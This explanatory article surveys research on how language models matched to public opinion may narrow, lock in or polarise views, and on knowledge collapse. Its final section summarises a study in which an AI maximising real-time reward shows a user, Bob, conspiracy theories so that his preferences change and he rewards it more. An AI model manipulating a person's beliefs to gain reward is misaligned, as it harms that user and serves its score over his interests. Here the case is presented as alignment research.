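To measure the range of ideas, they had a language model extract about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations. An algorithm then arranged the concepts in a tree, with specific ones at the ends of the branches and broad groups near the root. For any two concepts, one can find the smallest branch that contains both. If the whole tree has |T| concepts and that branch has |B|, the diversity of a set of messages is

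$$D = 1 - \frac{\log \mathbb{E}\left[\,|T|/|B|\,\right]}{\log |T|}$$

where 𝔼 is the average over random pairs of concepts from the messages. In a tree of 10,000 concepts, D is 1 if every pair is so unrelated that only the whole tree contains both. It is 0.5 if every pair shares a branch of 100 concepts, and 0 if all the concepts are identical. The measure is very sensitive to repetition. If one mention in ten is of the same concept and all the others are unrelated, D already falls to about 0.5, so a single popular subject can lower it a lot.

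The main analysis used only the 2.5% of concepts most closely tied to morality, politics or religion. Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. Other measures mostly showed the same decline for GPT-4, but for GPT-3.5 some rose and others fell. Some users may have moved certain tasks from one model to the other, but Qiu and colleagues doubt that this explains such a large difference on moral and political subjects.

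Qiu and colleagues looked for a kink, a sudden change in the slope of the diversity trend, at the three version changes that fell in periods with enough data. They reasoned that most other influences change gradually and would not produce a kink on the exact date of a version change. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three changes. The result for the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 was fairly consistent across measures. For the January 2024 version, only one of five alternative measures showed a significant decline, and one pointed in the opposite direction.

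Kinks in the overall trend could also come from a change in who was using the site. Qiu and colleagues therefore followed the most active 1% of users and estimated how each person's diversity changed with every new version, controlling for the date, the user's language and other factors. The estimates were negative on all six measures but statistically significant on only two, which measured how evenly a user's concepts were spread across topics (p = 0.035) and how little the topics of different conversations overlapped (p = 0.030). Neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for testing six measures. On the main measure, p was 0.07. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why diversity dropped when versions changed.

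Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) give more reasons for caution in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, which compares a later, larger release of WildChat with the chats of about 12,000 people who used Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024. WildChat contained unusually many expert users and automated requests, and it identified users only by a scrambled internet address, which several people can share. Individual Copilot users hardly changed their habits over six months. Most of the change in the overall figures came from new users who behaved differently from earlier ones.

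The tasks in WildChat also changed. Between March 2023 and August 2024, the share of conversations in which users asked the model to write something rose from 22.8% to 55.3%, while simple factual questions fell from 32.2% to 16.6%. A shift like this can affect the variety of concepts in users' messages even if nobody's opinions have changed.

A version change is also a doubtful measure of feedback, because a new version may be better at some tasks, write longer answers or refuse different requests, and any of these changes could affect what people ask next. To isolate the feedback, a developer would have to assign users at random to two versions that differ only in whether their training included recent data from users. Qiu and colleagues point out that AI companies are well placed to run randomized studies, and that outside researchers could alter chatbot answers through a browser extension.

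Even a clean result on this measure would describe the content of users' messages, not their opinions. If users' opinions on abortion moved from a 60–40 split to 95–5, the concepts in their messages could stay just as diverse. The WildChat analysis is therefore weak evidence that people discuss a narrower range of subjects, and it can't show whether there has been a change in the opinion shares that a matched model would learn.

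### When different audiences train different models

Qiu and colleagues assume that everyone uses the same AI. Törnberg and colleagues consider a market with several and describe a "centrifugal alignment spiral", in which politically different users choose different models, companies train each model on feedback from its own users, and the growing differences between models affect which one people choose next.

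The evidence for the first step comes from an earlier experiment by the same group, in which 1,884 Americans judged answers from four AI systems and then chose a system to use, with payment for accurate answers. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The partisan gap in choices was 10.3 percentage points in the first task and 19.9 points in the later, paid one, so paying for accuracy did not eliminate the gap. Overall, 71% of participants returned to a model they had preferred before.

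For the second step, Törnberg and colleagues trained pairs of identical models on simulated feedback. One copy in each pair had an audience of 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other had the reverse. The base model wrote eight answers to each of 500 OpinionQA questions, and 50 simulated users per question compared them. Each user preferred the answer with the most support in their party and rejected the one with the least. The researchers then tested both copies on 160 new questions on which the parties differ widely.

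The two copies chose different answers on 40.9% of these questions for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 20.6% for GPT-OSS-20B and 12.1% for Mistral-7B. In all five runs with each model, the copy with the mostly Democratic audience gave answers that were, on average, more popular among Democrats than the other copy's.

This feedback was far more one-sided than a real audience's would be. Suppose 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans would answer yes to a question. Two real audiences with these party mixtures would split 54–46 and 46–54. In the simulation, every Democrat prefers yes and every Republican prefers no, so the audiences split 90–10 and 10–90. Törnberg and colleagues describe the design as a stress test and don't use it to estimate what happens in today's market. With gentler training, the copies of Qwen differed on only 3.1% of the questions and the copies of Mistral on 3.8%.

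The differences sometimes spread to subjects that the training had left out. When the researchers excluded a whole area from training, such as foreign policy or economics, the copies of Qwen still differed on an average of 39.8% of the questions in that area, mostly in the expected partisan direction. The copies of Mistral showed a stable partisan difference mainly on economics and welfare. The copies of GPT-OSS also differed, but the direction varied with the subject and the wording of the prompt. Jo had found a similar spread between topics when training a model directly on survey shares.

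#### Pooling the feedback

In a further test with an even smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, the researchers gradually replaced each copy's own audience with feedback from the whole population.

| Feedback from the whole population | Unseen questions on which the copies differed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

With full pooling, the two copies learned from separate random samples of the same population, so the last figure shows roughly how much they would differ by chance. Each row comes from a single run, but the decline is large and steady. In a related test with the same separate audiences, increasing the feedback from 10 to 50 simulated users per question raised the difference between the copies from 20.6% to 32.9%.

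A company could also serve both parties with one model that adapts to each user. To test this, Törnberg and colleagues trained single models on equal amounts of Democratic and Republican feedback, stating the user's party each time. Mistral then gave Democrats and Republicans different answers to about 19–24% of new questions, and Qwen to only 3–4%. Mistral had shown the smallest difference between separately trained copies, so models that give similar answers to neutral questions can still give each party different ones. These results also come from one run per model.

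#### Choices and feedback over many rounds

Törnberg and colleagues combined the two steps in a simulation of 5,000 users and four models over 100 rounds. Everyone has a political position between −1 (left) and 1 (right), and users tend to choose a model close to their own position. In the main version, a model at position z then moves to

$$z' = z + 0.05\,(\bar f - z) - 0.01\,z$$

where f̄ is the average feedback from its users. The last term pulls every model toward the center, as a company might do through its own training rules.

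A model moves away from the center only if its users' average position is more than 1.2 times as far from the center as its own, so a model at 0.05 drifts to the right if its users average more than 0.06. A model whose users average 0.36 stops at 0.30. Small random differences at the start largely determined the models' final order, with a correlation of 0.97 between starting and final positions. When every model instead received the average feedback of all users, the differences between models shrank by 6% per round.

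Whether the differences grow in practice depends on how sensitive users are to a model's politics. The choice experiment is compatible with sensitivities both above and below the threshold for growth, and the main simulation used a value near the upper end of that range. The simulation also keeps every user's political position fixed, so it leaves out models' influence on opinion. The researchers do not know whether people would notice the differences between the copies they trained, and they suggest a blind test in which people choose between the two.

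### One shared model or several separate ones

The two studies reach opposite outcomes because they differ in who shares a model. In the theory of Qiu and colleagues, people lock in a belief because they all consult the same AI, which in turn learns from them. In the simulation by Törnberg and colleagues, the models diverge because each learns from a different audience. A remedy for either problem can therefore cause the other.

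Suppose 100 people consult one AI and all the trust levels are 0.12. The product in the lock-in formula is 100 × 0.12 × 0.12 = 1.44, which is above the threshold. If two AIs serve 50 people each and don't learn from each other, the product for each group is 0.72, which is below it, and both groups can keep learning from new evidence. But if people choose between the two AIs along party lines, each AI has a separate partisan audience, which could make the models diverge.

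Pooling feedback has the opposite effect, much like matching every model to one national distribution. The target is the same whichever users a model attracts, so a partisan audience can't shift the model toward its own views. Because everyone in effect consults a common source, the public doesn't fragment.

That common source also moves groups toward each other. Suppose a country has two equally large groups, and 80% of one and 20% of the other privately favor yes. If each group uses a model matched to its own members, both shares stay the same. If everyone uses a model matched to the national split of 50–50 and the influence weight is 0.2, the first group moves to 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 50 = 74%, and the second moves to 26%. The gap between them shrinks from 60 points to 48, while the national poll still shows 50–50. This happens whether or not the national split reflects the better arguments.

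Agreement between models also doesn't guarantee that they represent minorities. The pooling test recorded only the single answer each copy chose, and the two fully pooled copies agreed on about 96% of the questions. Two models that always gave the majority's answer would agree just as well.

Pooling feedback across companies would be hard. A developer can combine feedback from all its own users, but the spiral could continue between rival companies whose users differ politically. Törnberg and colleagues suggest shared reference datasets, common evaluation standards and independent audits. They expect voluntary cooperation to be fragile because companies want to protect their data and please their existing users.

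## Does the loop weaken a society's capacity to change its mind?

The share of Americans who thought the law should recognize marriages between same-sex couples rose from 27% in 1996 to 71% in 2022. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) reports that support has since slipped to 65%. Gallup had found earlier that older adults, Protestants and people in the South had moved from majority opposition to majority support since 1996. If Americans had been using a matched model all that time, it might have slowed the shift toward support, stopped it or made no difference.

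If the model had given each user one answer, about 27 of every 100 people who asked in 1996 would have heard the case for recognition, and 68 the case against. The table shows how many would have heard the case for recognition in later years. It uses polls in Gallup's *Values and Beliefs* (2026) and assumes the model changed nobody's mind.

| May poll | Public support | Users hearing yes, model still matched to 1996 | Users hearing yes, model matched to the previous May |
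|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 40% | 27% | 40% |
| 2011 | 53% | 27% | 44% |
| 2015 | 60% | 27% | 55% |
| 2022 | 71% | 27% | 70% |
| 2026 | 65% | 27% | 68% |

Yearly retraining would have kept the model fairly close to the public, even after support jumped 9 points between 2010 and 2011. A model that always gave the majority's answer would have done much worse, arguing against recognition to every user until 2011, when Gallup first found a majority in favor.

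The match would also have depended on which questions pollsters asked first. In May 2004, 42% of people supported recognition when asked after other questions about gay rights, but only 32% did that July, when the poll left out those earlier questions. That 10-point difference is as large as the biggest change in any single year.

The recent decline is also a test case, since a society that can change its mind can also reverse the change. Among Republicans, support fell from 55% in 2021 and 2022 to 37% in 2026, while Democrats stayed at 87%. Gallup notes that conservative leaders were pushing back against diversity programs during this period. A model that held national support at 71% would have prevented this decline too.

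### Delay and lock-in

A hypothetical example can add the feedback that the table leaves out. Suppose 25% of the public support a proposal, and new reasons would bring support to 60% if nobody used a model. The influence weight is 0.7, which is deliberately high. The largest estimate from the persuasion experiments was 0.21. Under the linear rule for opinion shares, the percentage in favor in the next poll is

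$$0.3 \times 60 + 0.7 \times \text{model's share} = 18 + 0.7 \times \text{model's share}$$

A faithful model starts at 25%, so the first poll finds 18 + 0.7 × 25 = 35.5% in favor. The developers match the second version to that figure, and the next poll finds 18 + 0.7 × 35.5 = 42.9%.

Now suppose the model sharpens. If a share q of the public says yes, the model says yes with probability

$$\frac{q^2}{q^2 + (1-q)^2}$$

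When 25% of the public is in favor, the first version answers yes 0.0625/(0.0625 + 0.5625), or 10%, of the time. In the next poll, 18 + 0.7 × 10 = 25% are in favor, as before, so the second version and every later one also answer yes 10% of the time.

| Poll | Support with a faithful model | Support with a sharpening model |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first version | 25% | 25% |
| After version 1 | 35.5% | 25% |
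| After version 2 | 42.9% | 25% |
| After version 3 | 48.0% | 25% |
| After version 4 | 51.6% | 25% |
| After version 5 | 54.1% | 25% |

Delay and lock-in are harms with different causes. Matching a model to old opinions causes the delay, and each new version reduces it, so that support is at 59% after ten versions. Exaggerating the majority causes the lock-in, and new versions don't help, because each one learns from a public that the previous version kept at 25% support. More frequent polling would shorten the delay but would not end the lock-in.

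The sharpening model can push opinion toward support as well as opposition. If support had started at 45% instead of 25%, the same formula would have raised it to 86%, far above the 60% that people would have reached without a model. Stronger reasons can also end the lock-in. If they were strong enough to bring private support to 65%, measured support would climb from its old level, slowly at first, to about 88%.

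People keep much of their private opinion and hear from friends, newspapers and opponents as well as from a model, which may limit the loop's effect. In the example, lock-in requires an influence weight of at least about 0.67, while the weight found in single conversations is 0.21. With a weight of 0.21, support under the sharpening model reaches 49.5% in the first poll and 57.7% in the second, and settles at about 63%. Years of regular use might have a larger effect than single conversations.

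The reply also covers only one route to lock-in. Qiu and colleagues describe another, the double counting of evidence, which can happen without sharpening.

### Who finds the new reasons

In the example, nobody has to look for new reasons, but in reality people have to find them, and they may search less if they can ask a model instead.

*Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) simulated 1,000 people in a world where the best way to behave had a 1% chance of changing at each step. People could try to work out the best behavior themselves, which carried a small penalty and succeeded about two-thirds of the time, or they could copy an AI without penalty. After every step, the AI adopted the population's current mix of behaviors, so it worked much like a matched model that gives each user one answer.

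About 58% of the people ended up with the best behavior, the same as in a population without AI. Copying the AI is attractive while most people are right, so more people do it. As they do, fewer people notice when the world changes, and the AI's answers go out of date more often. Copying spreads until it is no better than working things out for oneself. Alan Rogers found the same pattern, now known as Rogers' paradox, in 1988 for people who copy one another.

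Free access to the AI therefore did no lasting good or harm. Collins and colleagues did find harm when they changed the assumptions. If the AI updated too rarely, fewer people ended up with the best behavior, especially in a world that changed quickly. In another version, each use of the AI reduced a person's ability to learn alone by 10%. This also lowered the population's understanding, but understanding recovered when people could learn from each other as well, because they gradually abandoned the AI.

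In the same simulations, the whole population's understanding rose when people could check the AI's answers and work things out themselves if it was wrong. Someone who copies an AI that is right 58% of the time, then solves 63% of the cases it got wrong, ends up right about 84% of the time. Making the AI unavailable whenever people would do better alone reduced how much they relied on it but left their understanding unchanged.

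Checking works in the simulation because people can tell when a behavior fails. It is much harder to tell when a political argument is wrong. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people didn't seem to discount false claims much.

The other reply is that a model can learn from evidence as well as opinion. When the simulated AI could investigate the world easily and reliably, the population did substantially better. When the AI often reached wrong conclusions, the population did worse, unless people checked its answers. No data from real users support this reply yet. A model that follows the evidence will also sometimes depart from public opinion, which partly defeats the aim of matching it. And evidence about how a marriage law affects families isn't enough to decide whether the law is fair.

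#### Lost and outdated knowledge

Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, tested related ideas on real language models. Le distinguishes copies that lose information from copies that are accurate but out of date. Suppose each new model learns partly from fresh human data and partly from the previous model's output. Let φ be the chance that the fresh data contain a given fact, σ the chance that copying preserves it, and u the chance that it changes between versions. The share of facts that the models get right settles at

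$$q^* = \frac{\varphi}{1-(1-\varphi)\,\sigma\,(1-u)}$$

With φ at 0.3, the share is 100% if copying is perfect and no facts change. It falls to 81% if 10% of facts change between versions, even with copying still perfect, and to 60% if copying also loses a fifth of what it passes on.

Le trained successive versions of a small model on 2,000 invented facts that changed at a set rate. Faster change led to lower accuracy and more outdated answers. For facts that appeared rarely or moderately often, the formula predicted both to within 3 percentage points on average. Versions that built on their predecessor's weights retained more facts when the facts stayed the same, but gave more outdated answers when they changed. These results are evidence about models, but they concern facts with a correct answer, not opinions.

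Le also analyzed what happens when the people who write the fresh data can ask the model instead of finding things out. Whether or not the world changes, somebody has to keep making the effort to learn things firsthand. Otherwise φ falls to zero, and eventually so does the models' knowledge.

#### When effort itself declines

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) gives a more pessimistic account of the same problem. In its mathematical model, a good decision requires general knowledge and knowledge of one's own situation, and the same effort produces both. For example, someone who studies traffic figures to plan a commute may also learn how car-free streets affect a city, and other people can use that knowledge. An AI that recommends a route leaves the commuter little reason to study the figures. This does the commuter little harm, but other people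 miss out on the general knowledge the commuter might have gained and shared.

If X is the precision of the community's general knowledge, it changes according to

$$\frac{1}{X_{t+1}} = \frac{1}{X_t + kE_t} + \Sigma^2$$

where E is everyone's total effort, k is how much knowledge each unit of effort adds, and Σ² is how much the world changes in each period. Suppose X is 4 and Σ² is 0.05. If effort adds 1 in each period, the stock stays at 4. If effort halves and stays there, the stock gradually falls to about 2.9.

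Whether the decline stops depends on how strongly people respond to it. With less general knowledge, studying one's own situation is also less useful, so people may cut their effort again. Acemoglu and colleagues show that a self-reinforcing collapse of knowledge is possible only if the elasticity of effort is above 4. At that value, a 10% fall in the reward for learning cuts people's effort by about a third. Below it, more accurate AI still reduces shared knowledge, but the decline levels off. Above it, a community that starts with enough knowledge can maintain it until the AI's accuracy passes a critical level, after which knowledge disappears whatever the starting point.

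The complete collapse also depends on the assumptions that personal advice is useless without general knowledge and that the AI adds no general knowledge of its own. When the researchers let AI add some, some general knowledge remained even in the collapsed state. Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary of the research, adds that mandatory professional training makes collapse less likely because people can't cut their learning so sharply. Pooling what people learn, for example in public forums and open repositories, also helps.

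Kallel and El Louadi (2026) point out in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* that nobody has measured the elasticity. The most relevant data come from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, the number of questions fell by about a quarter relative to comparable sites. This could mean that programmers are producing less shared knowledge. They might also be having the same discussions in private chats and company wikis, or using the time they save to solve harder problems and later publishing the solutions.

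The danger is that private opinion would stop responding to the world. In the example with the faithful model, support rose because private opinion had already moved to 60%. If too few people look for reasons, private opinion might stay at 25%. A faithful model would then match it perfectly, so comparing the model's answers with the polls would not reveal the problem.

### Whether minority views stay visible

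John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) makes the classic case for protecting dissent. He argued that an unpopular opinion may be true or contain part of the truth. Even if it is false, people who never have to answer it will hold the accepted opinion as a "dead dogma", without understanding the reasons for it. He also thought it important to hear an opinion from people who actually believe it and will do their best to defend it.

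A model matched to public opinion only partly exposes its users to minority views. A user who receives a single answer may never hear the minority's view, and a user who is told that 27% of people hold a view still doesn't learn why they hold it.

Visibility can also determine whether a minority wins. In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) paid people in online groups of 20 to 30 for choosing the same name as their partner for a person in a photograph. Once a group had agreed on a name, the researchers added people who always used a different one. The group generally switched to the new name when these newcomers reached about 25% of its members, and kept the old name when there were fewer.

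Suppose, as a rough illustration, that 28% of the public are committed to a new view, and that people hear half of what they hear about it from one another and half from a model. If the model is faithful, 28% of what they hear supports the view. The sharpening model from the earlier example would support it only 13% of the time, lowering the total to about 21%. A minority large enough to change a convention could then look too small to do so. But the threshold may well differ for moral and political beliefs, because the participants had no reason other than the payment to prefer one name over another.

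#### Knowledge collapse

*AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) describes how rare ideas could disappear over time. Knowledge collapse is a narrowing of the information available to people and of what they think is available or worth looking for. In the paper's simulation, 25 people decide whether to learn from the full range of knowledge or from a cheaper AI that leaves out everything far from the average. Public knowledge consists of the 100 most recent things anyone has learned. People can see how useful each source was in the past, so they have some reason to seek out what the AI omits.

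Peterson measured the gap between public knowledge and the truth on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). With no price advantage for the AI, the gap was 0.09 after nine generations. It was 0.22 when AI content was 20% cheaper and 0.40 when it was 50% cheaper.

These results depend on how much the AI leaves out. In the main version, it omitted everything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the average, which is about half of a bell curve. When it omitted only what was more than two standard deviations away, the effect was minimal. The progressive collapse happened only when new generations mistook the current range of public knowledge for the full range. Otherwise, the rarest knowledge became scarcer, but the loss didn't keep getting worse. People also lost less rare knowledge when they noticed its value sooner.

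To show what models leave out, Peterson asked two small models, Phi-2 and a version of Llama 2, to list twenty languages, 100 times each. They mentioned Italian, which has about 68 million speakers, 508 times. They mentioned a sign language only once, although about 72 million people use one. Peter and colleagues add that the information people can easily find influences which issues they consider important, so a narrow range of answers could shape political agendas.

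#### What a faithful match would protect

A model that faithfully matches public opinion would still present minority views, which directly answers the concern that they will disappear. In 1996, such a model would have presented the case for same-sex marriage to about 27 in every 100 users, while a model giving only the majority view would have presented it to none. Peterson's simulation indirectly supports this point, since little knowledge disappeared when the AI covered nearly the full range.

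Le found a similar difference with a simple statistical model that learned from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* and then, over twelve generations, from its own output. The data retained 20% of their original rare words when Le kept a random half of the output for training, but only 2% when Le kept text that looked typical of the book, judged by its resemblance to a reference sample. Replacing 10% of the training text with fresh passages from the book, without any filter, raised the share of rare words retained to 49%.

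Developers may struggle to make a model faithfully match public opinion in conversation, since Jo's training on survey shares had no clear effect on written replies. Nobody has tested whether such a match preserves minority views among the model's users.

### Correcting a mistaken majority

A society also needs to be able to drop a false belief that most people hold, and AI can help with this. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo talked with more than 2,000 Americans about a conspiracy theory each of them believed, and answered the specific evidence each person gave. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later.

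There is strong evidence that conversations with AI can correct false beliefs, but it comes from a chatbot instructed to argue against them. A model matched to public opinion would repeat a false belief as often as the public holds it, so its effect would depend on whether the truth is more persuasive than the false belief.

Suppose 80 of 100 people hold a false belief. Half of the believers who hear the evidence against it change their minds, while a tenth of the others adopt the false claim when they hear it. People keep the view they end up with. A matched model that gives one answer per user presents the evidence to 16 of the 80 believers, and 8 of them change their minds. It presents the false claim to 16 of the 20 others, and 1 or 2 of them adopt it. The share of people who hold the false belief falls to about 74%. If the developers keep retraining the model to match public opinion,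 the share falls to 66%, 57% and then 47%.

A model that always presented the evidence would bring the belief down to 40% in the first round, while one that always gave the majority's answer would raise it to 82%. A faithfully matched model therefore lets a better argument change public opinion, but more slowly than a model that always presents the evidence.

The example assumes that people find the truth much more convincing, which isn't always the case. If both sides were equally persuasive, the matched model would leave the false belief at 80% indefinitely.

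### One model or several

If one model that everyone uses can narrow what people know, using several different models might prevent this. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (Hodel and West, 2025) tested this idea by dividing the same amount of training text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model. In each of ten rounds, the models generated new text, and the researchers pooled this text and divided it among the models again for further training. The researchers then measured how well the models predicted human-written text.

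A single model did best over the first two or three rounds because it had the most text to learn from, but it then deteriorated quickly. Over all ten rounds, a group of four models did best. With larger models of 350 million parameters, groups of 16 did best. Replacing a tenth of the generated text with human text narrowed the differences, but several models still did better than one.

This reply is supported by real training runs as well as theory. However, the models in the experiment were tiny by current standards, and the researchers measured how well they predicted text, not whether opinions survived. The researchers also divided the text at random. In the simulations by Törnberg and colleagues, learning separately from politically different audiences made the models diverge along party lines.

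Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, reach a similar conclusion mathematically. Each person starts with one noisy piece of information and then repeatedly averages their belief with those of their contacts and the output of an AI. The AI's output a moves toward a weighted average m of everyone's current beliefs:

$$a(t+1) = \rho\,a(t) + (1-\rho)\,m(t)$$

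A smaller ρ means faster updating. The model measures how far the shared belief ends up from the average of everyone's original information. It can't show whether minority views survive, because everyone in it eventually reaches the same belief, with or without AI.

When people mostly talk within their own group, the larger group already has too much influence. An AI that updates quickly learns this distorted mix of opinions and passes it back to everyone. The paper proves that when the AI updates too fast, no meaningful range of training weights improves the result across all plausible social networks. Such a range does exist when the AI updates slowly enough. Giving the minority more weight helps when groups are moderately separated, but can make the result worse when they are very separated.

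This appears to contradict Collins and colleagues, who found that slow updating does harm. The difference is that people in the first model receive no new information after the start, while the world in the simulation keeps changing. Fast retraining can repeatedly feed back old social biases, and slow retraining can leave a model out of date. The best retraining speed for a matched model would depend on how often new reasons appear, which nobody has measured for real political questions.

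In the mathematical model, AIs that specialize in particular topics or communities avoid much of this conflict. They improve the final belief even with fast updating, because an error in one area doesn't automatically spread to the others. Replacing them with a single AI makes people's beliefs less accurate on at least one topic.

However, people may not choose the kind of AI use that preserves variety. In *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) compared simulated people who use AI for suggestions with others who let it do most of the work. They assumed that letting AI do most of the work halves both the errors people make in learning a skill and the variation between them, while asking only for suggestions reduces errors by 20% and variation by 5%.

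Groups that let AI do the work were ahead at first, but groups that used it only for suggestions overtook them after 18 generations, because greater variation gave them more exceptional results to build on. Individuals who copied successful people still switched to letting AI do the work, since it gave them better results at the time. Using AI only for suggestions could survive when strong boundaries between groups let the more inventive ones keep their advantage. These outcomes follow from assumed effects of AI on learning, and no study has yet observed them over several generations of people.

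## Which opinions to match when the model influences them

When people's poll answers depend partly on a model, its developers have to decide whose opinions to match and from what date. If the model had no influence on its users, the latest poll would be the obvious choice.

Suppose 40% of a country supported a proposal before a matched model came out. New reasons then raised private opinion to 55%, but the model's first version still answered yes 40% of the time. With an influence weight of 0.4, support in the next poll is 0.6 × 55 + 0.4 × 40 = 49%. Support is 55% among people who don't use the model, and it reached 62% in a random sample of citizens who studied the proposal and discussed it at length. The developers must now choose which opinions to match in the second version and all later ones.

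| Target | Model's share of yes answers | Eventual support if people return to their private views between rounds | Eventual support if people keep the views they form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion before release | 40% | 49% | 40% |
| Current opinion | 49%, then the result of each new poll | 55% | 49% |
| Opinion of non-users | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Opinion after deliberation | 62% | 58% | 62% |

All four models match some version of public opinion, yet support could end up anywhere between 40% and 62%. A fifth possible target is the opinion that would result from the best use of the model, but no one can put a number on it without first deciding what "best" means.

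### What each target needs and whom it would upset

Matching opinion from before release requires only old polls, which no model has influenced. But it holds back every later change of mind, and if people keep the views they form, it gradually undoes changes that have already happened. Supporters of the proposal would object, as would people who were too young to take part in the old polls. Developers would also have no polls to match on questions that pollsters hadn't yet asked.

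Current opinion is the easiest target to keep up to date, because it needs only regular polls. Matching it respects the views people hold, including any they adopted after hearing a good argument from the model. But it also carries the model's past influence into each new version. A party that lost support after the release could reasonably ask how much of the loss came from the model.

The opinion of non-users comes closest to what the public would think without the model. To measure it, developers need a survey panel of people who don't use the model but otherwise resemble those who do. This target can still change in response to new reasons, as long as they reach people other than through the model. However, it treats all the model's influence as an error to remove. Someone who gave up a conspiracy theory after talking with a chatbot might object to having their new view excluded when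 the views of people who avoid chatbots are counted.

Informed deliberation is a more demanding standard. In a deliberative poll, organizers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, let them discuss the issue in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. *DeliberationBench* uses four such polls, held in the United States between 2019 and 2023 with 2,460 participants in total. The polls yielded only 65 usable proposals, far fewer than the number of ordinary poll questions in OpinionQA. The researchers left out immigration and other issues because relevant information had changed within a few years.

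Using this target means deliberately steering the public toward what a small group concluded. Other voters could object that they never chose that group, and critics could dispute the choice of briefing materials. The researchers acknowledge the problem of selection and the method's roots in Western liberal democracy. They also don't recommend training models to reproduce the results. A model could move opinion in the same direction as deliberation by quite different means, and it might sometimes have good information that the deliberators lacked.

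The fifth target is the opinion people would reach if the model served them as well as possible, for example by presenting the strongest evidence and helping them check it. Nobody can poll that opinion, so developers would have to predict what the public would come to believe under each possible version of the model, and then decide which result they preferred. Anyone who disagreed with the standard behind that decision would have grounds to object.

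Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, objects to combining people's preferences at all. If 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful qualifications, training on the average gives everyone direct answers. Gârbacea proposes that models instead learn each user's preferences, within shared safety limits. Gârbacea concedes that this could trap people in filter bubbles or lock in their values, but argues that developers can manage these risks. Developers would still have to choose which preferences to match, because a personalized model can also change the preferences of its one user.

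### Eight answers for one person

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this problem for a single person. Researchers commonly describe an AI's task as a Markov decision process. At each step, the AI takes an action, the situation changes, and a fixed reward function scores the result. Carroll and colleagues let the person's reward function change too, partly because of what the AI does. They use θ for the person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, and R_θ for how the person would score an action in that state of mind. The AI's total score over H steps is

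$$U = R_{\theta}(s_1, a_1) + R_{\theta}(s_2, a_2) + \dots + R_{\theta}(s_H, a_H)$$

Here s is the situation at each step and a is the AI's action. The formula is incomplete until someone chooses which θ to use at each step, and that choice determines what counts as good behavior.

In the paper's main example, an AI can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't believe in them at first, and he gives 10 points to the AI doing nothing and −100 to being shown one. Seeing one turns him into a believer, who gives 100 points to seeing more and −100 to the AI doing nothing. If the AI stops, he goes back to his original views.

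Suppose the AI maximizes the sum of Bob's scores, each given in his state of mind at the time. Over two steps, doing nothing scores 20 points and showing him conspiracy theories scores −100 + 100 = 0. Over three steps, the totals are 30 and 100, so converting him now scores higher. Over ten steps, the totals are 100 and 800.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to choose whose evaluation counts. The table gives the best behavior under each when Bob starts as a non-believer and there are at least three steps.

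| Notion of alignment | Whose evaluation counts | Shows Bob conspiracy theories? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob at each moment | Always | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Bob at the end | Always | Ignores all his earlier objections |
| Initial reward | Bob at the start | Never | Can lock in his starting views |
| Natural shifts | Bob as he would have developed without the AI | Never | Can still push people in unwanted directions |
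| Constrained real-time reward | Bob at each moment, but the AI may not alter how his views develop | Never | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Bob now, looking one step ahead | Never | Misses later harm |
| Privileged reward | A version of Bob that someone declares correct | Depends on the version | Someone has to choose the version |
| ParetoUD | Every possible Bob, none of whom may do worse than if the AI did nothing | Never | Often allows only inaction |

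Several of these notions protect Bob only because he starts as a non-believer. If he is already a believer when developers measure his preferences, maximizing his initial reward means showing him conspiracy theories forever. Even if he later lost interest by chance, the AI would convert him again. Measuring his preferences more often might not help, since a believer would ask for more conspiracy theories.

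In another example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would be unhappy as one. Under the initial, natural-shifts and myopic notions, the AI should push him into poetry anyway, because the Derek who has that ambition approves. Only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD avoid harmful influence on both Derek and Bob, wherever Bob starts, and in both cases they do so by having the AI do nothing. These two notions would make a tutor or a therapy chatbot useless if its benefits depended on changing people in ways that some version of them would resist.

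Better mathematics might not solve this. Carroll and colleagues keep all the numbers from Bob's example but change the story, so that an AI personal trainer nudges a woman named Diana to exercise. She dislikes the nudges when she is tired and welcomes them once she has energy. Many people would approve of influencing Diana but not Bob, yet the two problems are mathematically identical, so no rule that uses only these numbers can tell them apart.

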